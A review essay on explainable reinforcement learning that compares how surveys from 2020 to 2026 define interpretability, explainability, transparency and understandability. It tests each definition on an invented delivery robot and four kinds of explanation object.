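# Explainable reinforcement learning: its terms, their definitions, and how much research exists

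## Reinforcement learning agents and the terms borrowed from explainable AI

Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) is the part of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) that deals with reinforcement learning agents. XAI is research on making the outputs and workings of AI systems understandable to people. Reinforcement learning (RL) is machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error how to collect the most reward over time. An RL agent can perform well even when nobody can tell why it acts as it does. RL helped produce the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and companies use it to recommend products and to match drivers with passengers. Li (2022) describes these uses in *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* and counts explainability among the challenges that RL still faces.

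XRL researchers describe their aim as "interpretability", "explainability", "transparency" or "understandability", but they do not agree on what these words mean. They took the words from general XAI, where researchers already disagreed about them and mostly had other kinds of system in mind. Research on XRL also looks scarce. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Puiutta and Veith (2020) wrote that they knew of no earlier overview of XRL methods, and they contrasted the abundant work on XAI with the smaller amount on RL.

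### States, actions and rewards

At each step, an RL agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and takes an action. The environment then returns a number, called the reward, and a new state. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state.

Li contrasts this arrangement with supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples labeled with the right answer. An RL agent has no such labels. Its reward measures how well things went but does not show whether another action would have gone better, and every action changes the situations the agent meets later.

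What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of all rewards still to come, in which later rewards usually count for less. If r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it and so on, the return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. A policy in symbols is π(a | s), the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The action-value function, or Q function, gives the return to expect if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on:

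Q(s, a) = E[G | s, a]

E stands for the expected value, the average over all possible random outcomes. An agent that knows the Q function of the best possible policy can act well without knowing anything else, because it can choose the action with the highest value in each state.

An invented delivery robot shows how the numbers work. It carries one parcel and has two actions, "deliver" and "charge". A delivered parcel earns 10 points. A robot stranded on the road with a flat battery costs 20. Either event ends the round. Charging earns nothing and takes one step, and after it a delivery always succeeds. Let γ be 0.9. Now suppose that the battery stands at 30%, that the customer lives 4 km away, and that the trip succeeds seven times in ten on such a charge. If the robot delivers straight after charging, the two values are

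Q(s, deliver) = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1

Q(s, charge) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9

so the robot should charge. With γ at 0 it would look only at the next reward, compare 1 with 0, and set off. Li illustrates the same trap with a route-finding problem, in which a traveller who steps to the nearest point first misses the shortest path. With a full battery the preference flips, since delivering is then worth 10 and charging still 9.

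### Why a neural-network policy is hard to read

If there were only a few states, designers could write all the Q-values in a table and read off the policy. Real robots meet far too many states for that, so designers replace the table with a function that estimates the values. In deep RL, this function is a neural network. Suppose the robot's network takes in six measurements (battery charge, distance to the customer, distance to the charger, parcel weight, temperature and hour of day), passes them through two layers of 64 units each and outputs one Q-value per action. Even this small network has 4,738 adjustable numbers, here called weights. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) point out in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that deep networks in general have hundreds of layers and millions of parameters.

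Printing the 4,738 numbers would do little to explain the robot's behaviour. Every unit in the first layer mixes all six measurements, and every unit in the second mixes all 64 results of the first, so no single weight represents "low battery". The network also uses the same weights in every state, so changing one can alter the robot's behaviour in unrelated situations. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) defines a black box as a model that is too complicated for any human to comprehend or that its owner keeps secret. Publishing the weights would mean the network was no longer secret, but it would still be just as complicated.

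RL adds a difficulty of its own because the value 9 for "charge" summarises a trip that has not happened yet. A reader could follow all of the network's arithmetic and still not know which future events the 9 summarises. Puiutta and Veith call neural network policies "very hard (if not impossible) to interpret".

### Four objects to judge

People who want to understand the robot might be offered any of four things, all of them invented for the sake of comparison:

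- (A) The neural network itself, with every weight published.
- (B) A policy of three rules, learned directly by trial and error, which runs the robot in place of a network. The robot charges if the battery is below 25%; it charges if the battery is below 50% and the customer is more than 3 km away; otherwise it delivers.
- (C) A decision tree, which is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, trained to imitate the network. Engineers recorded what the network did in thousands of states and fitted the tree to the record. In new states the tree picks the same action as the network 95 times in 100. The network still runs the robot.
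- (D) A sentence generated to justify one action: "The robot is charging because the battery would not last the trip." A separate language model wrote it, after training on sentences that human operators had written in similar situations.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a precedent for Object D, a system by Krening and colleagues in which one model learns to act and another learns to put the agent's situation into words. The second model trains on explanations from human players, so its sentences can sound plausible without describing how the agent reached its decision.

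Puiutta and Veith sort XAI methods by when they produce an explanation and by how much it covers. An intrinsic method, such as the one that produced B, makes a system readable from the start, usually by limiting its complexity. A post-hoc method explains a system after its training has ended, as C and D do for A.

Explanations also differ in coverage. A global explanation describes the whole policy, while a local explanation describes one decision. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, suggest that people need global explanations when they look for bias or do science, and local ones when they want the reason for one decision, such as a refused loan. B and C are global, and D is local. A global explanation often provides local ones too. For example, following the tree's branches for a battery at 30% and a customer 4 km away explains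 that one choice, which is probably why Puiutta and Veith list soft decision trees under both headings. Building a global explanation from local ones is harder, because somebody has to check that they fit together. Lipton warns that a saliency map, an image that marks the parts of an input to which an output is most sensitive, may look quite different after a move of a single pixel.

The line between intrinsic and post-hoc methods is also not always clear. Puiutta and Veith list a method by Verma and colleagues as intrinsic, though it begins with an ordinary neural network. The method then uses the network to guide a search for a program in a human-readable language that behaves as much like the network as possible. The program is an imitation, like C, but it controls the machine itself, as B does. The classification here depends on which object controls the machine, which the term "post-hoc"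 does not specify.

### Interpretability as something a person can do

Doshi-Velez and Kim adapted a dictionary entry to define interpretability as being able to explain something to people or put it in "understandable terms". They admitted that a formal definition of explanation remained elusive, so their definition depends on the words "explain" and "understandable" without giving a test for either.

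Most of their paper addresses that gap. They propose three grades of evidence. The most demanding has experts use the explanation in their real work, such as doctors making diagnoses. The next has ordinary people do a simplified task. The least demanding involves no participants and replaces human judgement with a formal measure, such as the sparsity of a model. They consider such a measure most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that it tracks what people can understand.

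They also argue that the need for interpretability comes from an incomplete statement of the problem, where the designers cannot write down everything they care about. The delivery robot loses 20 points when it is stranded but none when it blocks a wheelchair ramp, because its designers did not think of ramps. Lipton similarly attributes the demand for interpretability to a mismatch between the objective a system optimises and the real consequences of using it. He doubts that switching to RL would remove the mismatch, since RL also depends on a well-defined numerical objective.

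*Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) defines a method as interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". The paper presents a program that summarises a large dataset by picking typical examples, called prototypes, and examples that the prototypes fail to cover, called criticisms. In a pilot study, people saw six groups of similar animals, such as kinds of fox, and had to assign a new picture to the right group.

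The results of *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* appear on pages reproduced in Jitkrittum's (2017) reading-group slides. Participants who saw prototypes and criticisms got 87.5% right, compared with 75% for prototypes alone, 55% for a random sample and 56% for all the images. Those who saw prototypes alone were the quickest, at 1.04 minutes a question, compared with 1.37 when criticisms were added. Adding criticisms therefore helped participants answer "correctly" but not "efficiently", and the definition doesn't specify how to weigh the two. The paper reports four participants, the slides by Kim and colleagues report three, and scores varied widely, so the results illustrate how to run such a test but provide little evidence about which display is better.

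These two definitions conflict less than Puiutta and Veith suggest by quoting them against each other as a sign that the field has no agreed meaning. Been Kim is an author of both papers, and the 2016 paper offers its definition only for that work. The 2017 paper also includes prediction, as one of several tests for simplified tasks. In this test, people receive an explanation and an input and must say what the model will output. In another, they must say what would have to change for the output to be different.

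Still, being able to predict a robot's decisions is different from understanding them. A shopkeeper who has watched the robot for a month may foresee when it will charge without knowing what makes it do so. An engineer may follow an explanation of one decision and still guess the next one wrong. The robot is interpretable to the shopkeeper if interpretability is defined by prediction, and to the engineer if it is defined by explanation.

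### Transparency and its three levels

Lipton argued that "interpretability" covers several separate ideas, which he grouped under transparency and post-hoc interpretability. Transparency concerns how a model works. Post-hoc interpretability concerns what else people can learn from a trained model, through text, pictures, local explanations or similar examples.

He divided transparency into three levels. Simulatability means that a person can work through every calculation from the input and parameters to the output in reasonable time. Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will arrive at a unique solution, but they have no comparable guarantee for deep networks.

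No type of model automatically has any of these levels. Lipton concluded that linear models, rule systems and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, because a long enough rule list or a deep enough tree is harder to understand than a compact neural network. He described two versions of simulatability for trees, one that depends on the size of the whole tree and one that depends on the length of the path to a single answer. Decomposability can also mislead, because the weight that a linear model gives to vaccination when predicting flu looks meaningful whether it is positive or negative, yet its sign can depend on whether the model also includes old age or a weak immune system as features.

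Lipton noted that humans have none of the three forms of transparency. They explain their choices afterwards, perhaps through a process separate from the one that made them. If humans count as interpretable, they do so only in the post-hoc sense.

XRL authors adopted this scheme even though Lipton had mainly discussed supervised learning and named RL as a direction for future work. Simulatability is about whether a person can work out one output from one input. But the robot makes many decisions in a day, and each depends on what happened in the environment after the last one. A person who can calculate any single decision may still have no idea where the robot will be at noon.

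The terms have also changed in meaning since 2016. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) keeps the names of all three levels but defines algorithmic transparency as people's ability to understand the procedure by which a model generates its output. Its example is a program that finds the most similar known case and copies its label. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) cites Lipton but uses a similar definition, requiring that the mathematical process from input to output be open to scrutiny. Lipton's definition was about training, while the newer ones are about the finished model, so a model could meet one and fail the other.

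Simulatability, by contrast, has a second name. According to *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018), it corresponds to what Molnar and colleagues call global holistic model interpretability.

### One word or two

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation. He used "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably and adopted Biran and Cotton's definition for both, the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. He distinguished these from "explanation", which he treated as post-hoc, following Lipton. Explaining a decision is one way to help an observer understand it, and another is to make decisions that are easier to understand in the first place.

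Miller also distinguished justification from explanation. A justification shows why a decision is good, but doesn't necessarily describe how it was made. For example, "Stranding is worse than a late parcel" would justify the robot's decision to charge even if its network had actually reacted to the hour of day.

His review also has a finding that applies directly to agents that choose between actions. People usually ask why something happened rather than something else they had expected, and they often leave the alternative unspoken. An answer to such a question is a contrastive explanation. "The battery was at 30%" explains why the robot charged rather than delivered, but not why it went to the charger by the station rather than the nearer one, because a low battery is a reason to go to either.

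Rudin contrasts "interpretable" with "explainable" machine learning. She describes an interpretable model as one whose designers constrained its form so that it is useful to someone or obeys what people know of the subject, and adds that no single definition can serve every field. In "explainable" machine learning, people leave the black box in place and build a second model to account for it, a practice she wants them to give up in favour of interpretable models. Miller's introduction applies both "interpretability" and "explainability" to decisions generated with a human reader in mind. Two readers who each followed one of these papers could therefore agree on every fact about a system but disagree about whether it was explainable.

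Rudin's first objection to the second model is that "explanations must be wrong". If an explanation matched the black box completely, it would be the same model, and nobody would need the black box. If it agrees 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is false, and the user cannot tell which. Even an explanation that matches the outputs can misrepresent how the black box produced them. A model that uses race may closely match the outputs of one that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, because race is correlated with both. The explanation would then give being black as the reason a person is high-risk, although the original model never used race. Rudin would rename most such explanations "summaries of predictions".

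The argument is strong against a surrogate model, a simpler model trained to imitate an opaque one and used to explain all its behaviour. It is weaker against a claim about a single decision. "With the battery at 60% and everything else unchanged, the robot would have delivered" can be exactly true of the network without reproducing the rest of its behaviour. Rudin objects to such claims for a different reason, that they may leave out too much to be useful. Her example is the saliency map, which can mark nearly the same pixels as evidence for a Siberian husky and for a flute.

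She also disputes the belief that readable models must perform worse. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of rearrest, uses more than 130 factors, yet a list of three rules based on age and number of past crimes predicts rearrest equally well. Her evidence comes largely from structured data with meaningful features, and she grants that interpretability is much harder to define for images. Puiutta and Veith, by contrast, open their survey of XRL by assuming a trade-off between performance and transparency, though one of their own examples has mixed results. On a simulated race track, the readable programs of Verma and colleagues drove slower laps than the neural network, but they steered more smoothly, coped better with noise and blocked sensors, and did better on tracks not used in training.

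Three years after Rudin's paper, the survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reported that papers with "explainability" in the title are sometimes about interpretability, and vice versa. It described the literature as very hard to follow, "even for us".

### Understandability and the audience

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues tried to settle the vocabulary. They call the interchangeable use of "interpretability" and "explainability" a misuse that hinders common ground, a criticism that applies to Miller among others. They define interpretability as a passive property, the degree to which a model makes sense to an observer, and explainability as an active one, covering whatever a model does to clarify its own workings. A model is transparent if it is understandable by itself. Understandability, which they regard as the most essential concept in XAI, means that a person grasps what a model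 does without an explanation of its internal structure.

The scheme is inconsistent in places. The list of definitions that follows describes interpretability as the ability to explain or to provide meaning in understandable terms, which is almost the wording of Doshi-Velez and Kim, but an ability to explain is hardly a passive trait. The meaning of understandability also changes. It first concerns how the model works as a whole, which is a global question, and a few lines later it refers to how far a person can understand a decision made by the model, which is a local one.

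The word "intelligibility" has been used in two conflicting ways. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat it as equivalent to understandability, which doesn't require a person to look at the model's parts. Lipton had earlier linked the word, as Lou and colleagues used it, to decomposability, which requires every part of the model to have a meaning that a person can state.

Barredo Arrieta et al. (2020) define an explainable AI as one that, for a given audience, produces details or reasons that make its functioning clear or easy to understand. Their lasting contribution was to include the audience, since whether reasons are clear depends on who hears them. A delivery robot's mechanic and a customer waiting for a parcel can disagree about whether the same explanation is clear, and both can be right. Under this definition, nobody can call a system explainable without saying for whom, and Barredo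 Arrieta et al. concede that it is hard to gauge objectively whether someone has understood.

Accuracy went missing along the way. The entry for "explainability" in their list, which they took from an earlier survey, asks for an interface that is comprehensible to humans and also an accurate proxy of the decision maker. Their own definition asks only for clarity. An account can be clear and false, and a paper on language-processing systems, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, objects that current approaches often fail to keep plausibility apart from faithfulness to the system. (XRL authors mostly discuss the match between account and agent under the name of fidelity, and measuring it is a problem in its own right.)

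The founding texts disagree in substance as well as wording about how truthful an explanation must be. Miller allows that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better, if the purpose is to win trust or to get a person to act in some positive way. Lipton regards such explanations as the main danger of post-hoc methods, since a system tuned to satisfy its listeners may learn to produce plausible stories. He adds that people already do this, as when colleges and employers credited their choices to "leadership" or "originality" to disguise discrimination by race or gender.

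## How surveys of the field define the four terms

Anyone surveying XRL has to define some of these terms before classifying methods. Of nine overviews of the field published between 2020 and 2026, some attempted this and others avoided it, and no two used the same set of definitions. The question was still open in 2024, when Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, the organisers of a new workshop, asked in *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) what distinguishes explainability from interpretability, and how researchers could rigorously define the interpretability of a policy without user studies.

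Part of the difficulty is that each word can describe the model, the method that explains it, or the person who receives the explanation. Suppose the three rules of Object B hang in English on the wall of the delivery robot's depot, and a mechanic who reads only Polish starts work there. The policy hasn't changed. If the robot has become less interpretable, then "interpretable" describes a relation to a person. Otherwise it describes the model. If new explanation software would make the robot more explainable without any change to the network or the staff, then "explainable" describes the method.

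### A single word for the whole field

Puiutta and Veith saw two possible reasons for the confusion. Authors may use different words for one idea because the words have no official definitions, or they may have distinctions in mind that they don't explain. Puiutta and Veith therefore consulted an Oxford dictionary for learners of English. Its entries for "interpret" include explaining what something means, deciding that it has a certain meaning, and translating speech. Its entries for "explain" include giving a reason and telling people about something so that they easily understand it. They concluded from these entries that an explanation concerns what to convey, while an interpretation also concerns how to convey it.

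Lay users of an RL agent need both, so the survey proposed "interpretability" as the single term for everything. It means the ability to extract or generate explanations for a model's decisions and to present them so that non-experts understand them and can ultimately predict what the model will do.

The dictionary doesn't support choosing "interpretability" as the umbrella term very well. The entry for "explain" already includes making something easy to understand, which is a matter of how information is presented, and the entry for "interpret" includes explaining. The same entries would have justified "explainability" as the umbrella term, which is closer to the title of their survey. Their better argument is based on their finding that XRL methods often neglect the human side. If the definition of interpretability includes presentation, this neglect counts as a failure of interpretability.

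The first half of the definition describes a method, and the second half describes a person. An engineer can check alone whether software generates explanations, but finding out whether people predict better with them requires an experiment. The definition doesn't cover the case where people understand an explanation and still predict badly. It is also vague about who these people are, because "non-expert" is in parentheses, so the depot's mechanic may or may not count.

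Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, chose "explainability" as their umbrella term. They say it involves enabling people to understand how the agent makes decisions and what results from them, helping people predict its behaviour, and producing explanations suited to the user. They worried that vague definitions make XRL papers and their evaluation metrics hard to understand, and criticised many researchers for treating explainability as a subjective impression that needs no attention.

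They then split explainability into two kinds. Intrinsic explainability is a property of the agent's architecture, such as a decision tree or a set of logic rules, whose inner workings should be easy to follow throughout training and testing. Extrinsic explainability consists of extra information that accompanies a chosen action, such as a saliency map. They make this distinction because designers fix intrinsic explainability when they build the agent, whereas extrinsic explainability requires running the finished agent on an input.

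The general definition of explainability depends on whether people can understand a model, whereas intrinsic explainability depends on the type of model and extrinsic explainability on what a method adds. A decision tree with a thousand branches would therefore be intrinsically explainable even if nobody could understand it, in which case it would not meet the general definition.

Surrogates fit neither branch well. Object C is post-hoc, but it describes the whole policy instead of accompanying one action. Qing and colleagues place a similar method, VIPER, among their "self-explainable" agents, although it copies a trained neural network's policy into a decision tree. They also propose measuring the fidelity of an intrinsic explanation as the distance between an unexplainable policy and an explainable one. That works for a copy like C but makes no sense for B, which engineers trained directly,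 because there is no second policy to compare it with.

The most recent survey uses the terms more loosely. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) distinguishes methods that provide an explanation from methods that make an agent's behaviour transparent by design, but it counts both as explanations "by abuse of language" because both serve to make the agent's behaviour understandable to the user. As a result, "explanation" no longer indicates whether what is being explained is also what controls the agent.

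Saulières calls a policy "inherently understandable" if it is interpretable by its form, for example because it consists of rules or an equation, and separates such policies from surrogates, which imitate an opaque policy. Yet the survey groups both as interpretable policies and describes both as making the agent's decision-making transparent. According to Rudin's objection to surrogates, a tree like Object C can do that at most where it agrees with the network. Surrogates are nonetheless common in the literature. The survey lists 17 works in which a decision tree imitates an existing policy, compared with 10 in which the tree is the policy.

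### One word for the model and another for the method

*A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois, Weng and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between the two most common terms, interpretability and explainability. It defines interpretability as a passive quality of a model. Explainability is active and refers to any external method or proxy, usually post-hoc, that gives insight into how a trained model works and makes decisions. The survey uses "intelligibility" to cover both.

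Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define explainability as something the model does, whereas this proposal defines it as something engineers do to the model. Its first definition therefore describes the model and its second describes the method, which makes it the clearest of the proposals in theory.

The first argument for separating the terms is about risk. In driving or medicine, somebody should be able to inspect a policy before anyone deploys it, so the policy itself has to be readable. Glanois and colleagues also write that interpretability seems to offer a mechanistic understanding, of parts and processes, while explainability mostly offers a functional one, of goals and purposes. For example, "It is charging so that it won't be stranded" is a functional account of the robot.

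They qualify this contrast. Someone who thoroughly understands a decision can also answer "what if" questions, and a functional account is not enough for that. To say whether the robot would still charge if the parcel were twice as heavy, a person has to know something about how parcel weight affects the network's output. Post-hoc explanations should therefore also convey some understanding of the model.

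A more serious problem is that, according to the same passage, both notions are inseparable from the observer and the context, since an end user, an engineer and a legislator may find different things intelligible. A quality that varies with the observer isn't a quality of the model alone. The survey mostly avoids this problem by taking the point of view of a system designer. The Polish-speaking mechanic then doesn't affect the verdict, but only because the designer's understanding is the one chosen to count.

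In the abstract of their preprint, posted in December 2021 and revised in February 2022, Glanois and colleagues call interpretability "a property of a model" and explainability "a post-hoc operation, with the intervention of a proxy". In the abstract of the journal version, published under the same title (Glanois, Weng and colleagues, 2024), they call interpretability "an intrinsic property of a model" and no longer mention a proxy.

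A proxy is a stand-in for the model, like Object C, and the older abstract left it unclear whether an explanation without one would count, such as a saliency map that comes straight from the network. The body of the preprint already allowed a "methodology or proxy", so the shorter phrase brings the abstract into line with it. But the added word "intrinsic" makes interpretability look independent of any reader, which is hard to reconcile with the preprint's remarks about the observer.

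The preprint by Glanois and colleagues also adopts Lipton's three levels of transparency, although it presents them as possible definitions of interpretability. They found little to learn from applying these levels to a whole RL system, because a system is simulatable only if its inputs, its model of rewards and perhaps of the environment, and its way of deciding are all simple. They recommend judging each component separately, which suits RL better than giving an agent a single label.

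Object B shows why. Its three rules are easy to simulate, and they would stay just as readable if the robot had no distance reading and used a second neural network to estimate the distance from camera images. But nobody could then say why the network estimated that the customer was 4 km away. "Interpretable decision-making with uninterpretable inputs" describes that robot more usefully than either "interpretable" or "not interpretable".

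Bekkemoen (2023), in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, also calls interpretability passive and explainability active, but then uses "explainability" for the two together, as the subject of the whole field. In the paper's abstract, the word has a third meaning, our understanding of how the system makes its decisions. The context usually shows which meaning Bekkemoen intends, but a reader who quotes a single sentence could easily pick the wrong one.

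Bekkemoen's definitions also conflict with the survey's own classification. Bekkemoen follows Gilpin and colleagues, for whom an explainable system can justify its decisions, interact with people and undergo an audit. They hold that every explainable system is interpretable, but that some interpretable systems are not explainable. Taken strictly, this rules out explaining an opaque network after training, because the network is not interpretable and so cannot be explainable. Yet "post hoc explainability" is one of the classification's three main divisions, alongside interpretable agents and intrinsic explainability. Bekkemoen does introduce the discussion of the terms as a loose one.

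*Explainability in reinforcement learning* (Krajna, Brcic and colleagues, 2022) nearly swaps the meanings that these surveys give to explainability and interpretability. It defines explainability as a technical understanding of how a model's inputs lead to its outputs. A person with this understanding can generate an output and see how it arose from the input features, which is close to Lipton's simulatability. The paper defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present results in terms that people understand, which is Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition.

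Krajna and colleagues use "interpretability" in two senses. They first describe it as being able to explain what happens "behind the curtain", which concerns mechanism. A few sentences later they use it to refer to presentation, and they do not explain how the two senses are related.

Their most persuasive argument is about the role of prior knowledge. Drawing on work by Halpern and colleagues, they describe a man with lung disease who lives near a waste incinerator. Someone who knows where he lives needs to hear that the smoke carries particles deep into the lungs, while someone who knows that incinerators are dangerous needs only the address. The same applies to a dispatcher at the robot's depot. If she can see that the battery is at 30%, it helps to tell her that a 4 km trip fails three times in ten on that charge, but if she already knows the failure rate, she needs the battery reading.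 Their definition of explainability therefore depends on the person receiving the explanation, and it cannot be applied until somebody specifies what that person already knows.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) does not try to separate the terms. It covers papers that name explainability or interpretability as a goal, and it leaves the meaning of both words to those papers. Its background section distinguishes only two practices: intrinsic interpretability, which means building understandable models directly, and post-hoc interpretability, which means creating an additional model to explain an existing one.

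The second phrase is too narrow to cover the techniques they describe. One technique, by Greydanus and colleagues, blurs one part of the input image and measures how much the policy's output changes. It explains an existing model after training, without using an additional model.

### Transparency and understandability

The other two words get much less attention. Puiutta and Veith call transparency key to users' trust and say a later section formally defines it, but that section does not.

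Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2020), in *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to treating understandability as a term in its own right. In their account, it depends on the model's transparency and on human understanding. They define transparency as the model's capacity to be understandable by itself, as do Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, whose paper Díaz-Rodríguez also co-wrote. They give "explainability" no definition of its own and observe that the research community has not agreed on one.

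They base their proposal on the variety of audiences, which includes domain experts, people affected by decisions, developers, executives and regulators, each with their own goals. For example, a developer cares whether a model transfers to other tasks, because training one model for several tasks saves time, but a user may never notice. Under this proposal, the English rules on the depot wall remain just as transparent after the new mechanic arrives, but they become less understandable to the staff as a whole. None of the other surveys has a pair of terms that separates what depends on the model from what depends on the reader as clearly.

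However, these two definitions are circular. Understandability depends on transparency, which is the capacity to be understandable without help. To find out whether a model is transparent, one would have to show it to somebody, so transparency also depends on the audience.

Heuillet and colleagues also apply "transparent" more loosely than they define it. Their example of an algorithm that is understandable by itself is the decision tree, but their group of transparent RL methods includes several that keep a neural network. One of them is reward decomposition, which splits the reward into named parts and has the agent learn a separate value for each. For the delivery robot, the value of setting out at once would be split from a single 1 into 7 for the parcel (0.7 × 10) and −6 for the risk of being stranded (0.3 × −20), while the value of charging would be split into 9 and 0. A dispatcher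 could then see that the risk of being stranded is the main reason charging has the higher value. The method produces a good explanation along with the policy, but the network is still not understandable by itself, because the dispatcher could not see how it arrived at the 7 or the −6.

*Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Vouros, 2023) defines transparency quite differently, as the ability to generate explanations that people can understand in the setting where the system operates, within the constraints of that setting. It defines an interpretation as the content of an explanation, which comes from an interpretable model, and an explanation as the form in which that content reaches the user. Interpretability is a system's ability to supply the content, and explainability is its ability to put the content into a form.

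When the robot charges at 30% with a customer 4 km away, the content of the explanation is that its second rule applied, because the battery was below 50% and the customer was more than 3 km away. The form could be a sentence, a map or a flashing battery symbol on the dispatcher's screen. Under this definition, the robot is transparent if the dispatcher can understand the explanation while handling twenty other robots, so the same robot might be transparent in a quiet office but not in a busy depot. For Heuillet and colleagues, transparency was the property that didn't depend on the audience.

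Vouros wrote for operators, such as the staff of automated air traffic control, who must judge when to trust an agent, when to take over and when to give it further advice. He argues that they need a "qualitative understanding" of the agent, so that they can give the reasons for its actions and estimate how likely it is to act in a certain way, without asking where the numbers come from. This is a strong reason to tie transparency to the setting, because an operator with seconds to decide needs an explanation in a usable form.

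Vouros introduced these definitions to avoid overlap and circularity, but he defines an interpretation as the content of an explanation and an explanation as the presented form of an interpretation. Only the "interpretable model" that supplies the content could break this circularity, and the definitions include no criteria for what makes a model interpretable.

Glanois and colleagues use "transparent" in another sense, that of Lipton's algorithmic transparency. It describes the procedure that produced the robot's network, not the finished network or anyone who reads about it. The survey also uses the everyday meaning alongside this technical one, describing "transparent systems" as systems that somebody can inspect and verify before deployment.

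Dazeley and colleagues approached the subject from psychology. According to Krajna and colleagues, Dazeley's group treats XRL as a distinct branch of XAI and builds on a seven-category model of how lay people explain behaviour. Qing and colleagues mention perception, action, event, goal, expectation and disposition among the categories. Such an explanation would cite the robot's battery reading, its aim of delivering without getting stranded, and its expectation of failing three times in ten. The proposal specifies what a good explanation should contain and focuses on the person who asks for it.

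### The definitions side by side

The table gives each survey's own definitions and omits any that the survey only reports from other authors. A dash means the survey does not define the term separately.

| Survey | Interpretability | Explainability | Transparency | Understandability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puiutta and Veith | Generating explanations and presenting them so that lay users can predict the model | — | — (promised, not given) | — |
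| Heuillet and colleagues | — | — | Capacity of a model to be understandable by itself | Depends on transparency and on human understanding |
| Glanois and colleagues | Passive quality of a model | External method, usually post-hoc, that gives insight into a model | Of a learning algorithm: people understand its properties well | — ("intelligibility" covers the first two terms) |
| Krajna and colleagues | Ability to explain or present results in understandable terms | A person's technical understanding of how inputs lead to outputs | — | — |
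| Milani and colleagues | Only as "intrinsic" (building understandable models) and "post-hoc" (adding a model that explains) | — | — | — |
| Qing and colleagues | — | Enabling people to understand and predict the agent; intrinsic or extrinsic | — | — |
| Vouros | Ability to supply the content of explanations | Ability to present that content | Ability to generate explanations that people understand in the setting of use | — |
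| Bekkemoen | Passive | Active; also both together | — | — |
| Saulières | — | — ("explanation" covers both approaches) | Only as a contrast: readable by design | Only as "inherently understandable": readable by its form |

The understandability column has the fewest entries, although most of the other definitions depend on the term. They require results in "understandable terms" or a presentation that lay users can understand, or they describe transparent models as understandable by themselves. The surveys mostly treat "understandable" as needing no definition. Bekkemoen and Saulières both used "understandable" and "transparent" as search terms to find papers.

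### The four objects under each definition

None of the surveys discusses the delivery robot, so the verdicts below apply their definitions to it. Object A is the network with its weights published, B is the three rules that run the robot, C is the tree that imitates the network, and D is the generated sentence about one action. "Yes" means that the definition would allow the word for a robot that comes with that object.

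| Definition | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability: Puiutta and Veith | No | Yes | Yes | Only if it helps people predict |
| Interpretability: Glanois and colleagues, Bekkemoen | No | Yes | No | No |
| Interpretability: Krajna and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Interpretability: Vouros | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Interpretability: Milani and colleagues | No | Yes, intrinsic | Yes, post-hoc | Yes, post-hoc |
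| Explainability: Glanois and colleagues, Bekkemoen (narrow sense) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Explainability: Krajna and colleagues | No | Yes | For 95 states in 100 | No |
| Explainability: Qing and colleagues | No | Yes, intrinsic | No clear place | Yes, extrinsic, if accurate |
| Transparency: Heuillet and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No |
| Explanation: Saulières | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Object A meets none of the definitions, even those of "transparency", although many people outside the field would use that word to mean publishing every weight. It comes closest to meeting Krajna and colleagues' definition of explainability. A person with the published weights could carry out the network's 4,608 multiplications and generate the correct output, but could not see how that output arose from the battery charge and the distance.

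Object B meets almost all of the definitions. The exception is Glanois and colleagues' definition of explainability, which refers to an external operation on a trained model, and B needs no such operation. Calling B a contribution to "explainable RL" would therefore be wrong by their definition but right by that of Qing and colleagues.

The agreement about B also depends on its having only three rules. With 300, the definitions would give conflicting answers. Saulières calls a policy inherently understandable because of its form, and a long rule list has the same form as a short one. Qing and colleagues likewise name logic rules as a typical intrinsic architecture. Under Puiutta and Veith's definition, the 300 rules would qualify only if lay users could predict the robot's behavior from them. Under Krajna and colleagues' definition, they would qualify only if someone could work through them.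 Glanois and colleagues are closer to these last two definitions, since they accept Lipton's point that a very deep tree may not be simulatable.

How C is classified depends mainly on whether "interpretable" refers to the tree or to the robot. Everyone would agree that a small decision tree is readable. But Glanois and colleagues judge the model that makes the decisions, which is still the network, so under their definition adding the tree makes the robot explainable but no more interpretable. Puiutta and Veith ask what users can do with the explanation, and a tree that matches the network in 95 states out of 100 would probably help users a good deal. Milani and colleagues count surrogates as post-hoc interpretability but add a caution that would improve all the other definitions: however well the tree imitates the network, it explains an approximation of the original policy and not the policy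 itself.

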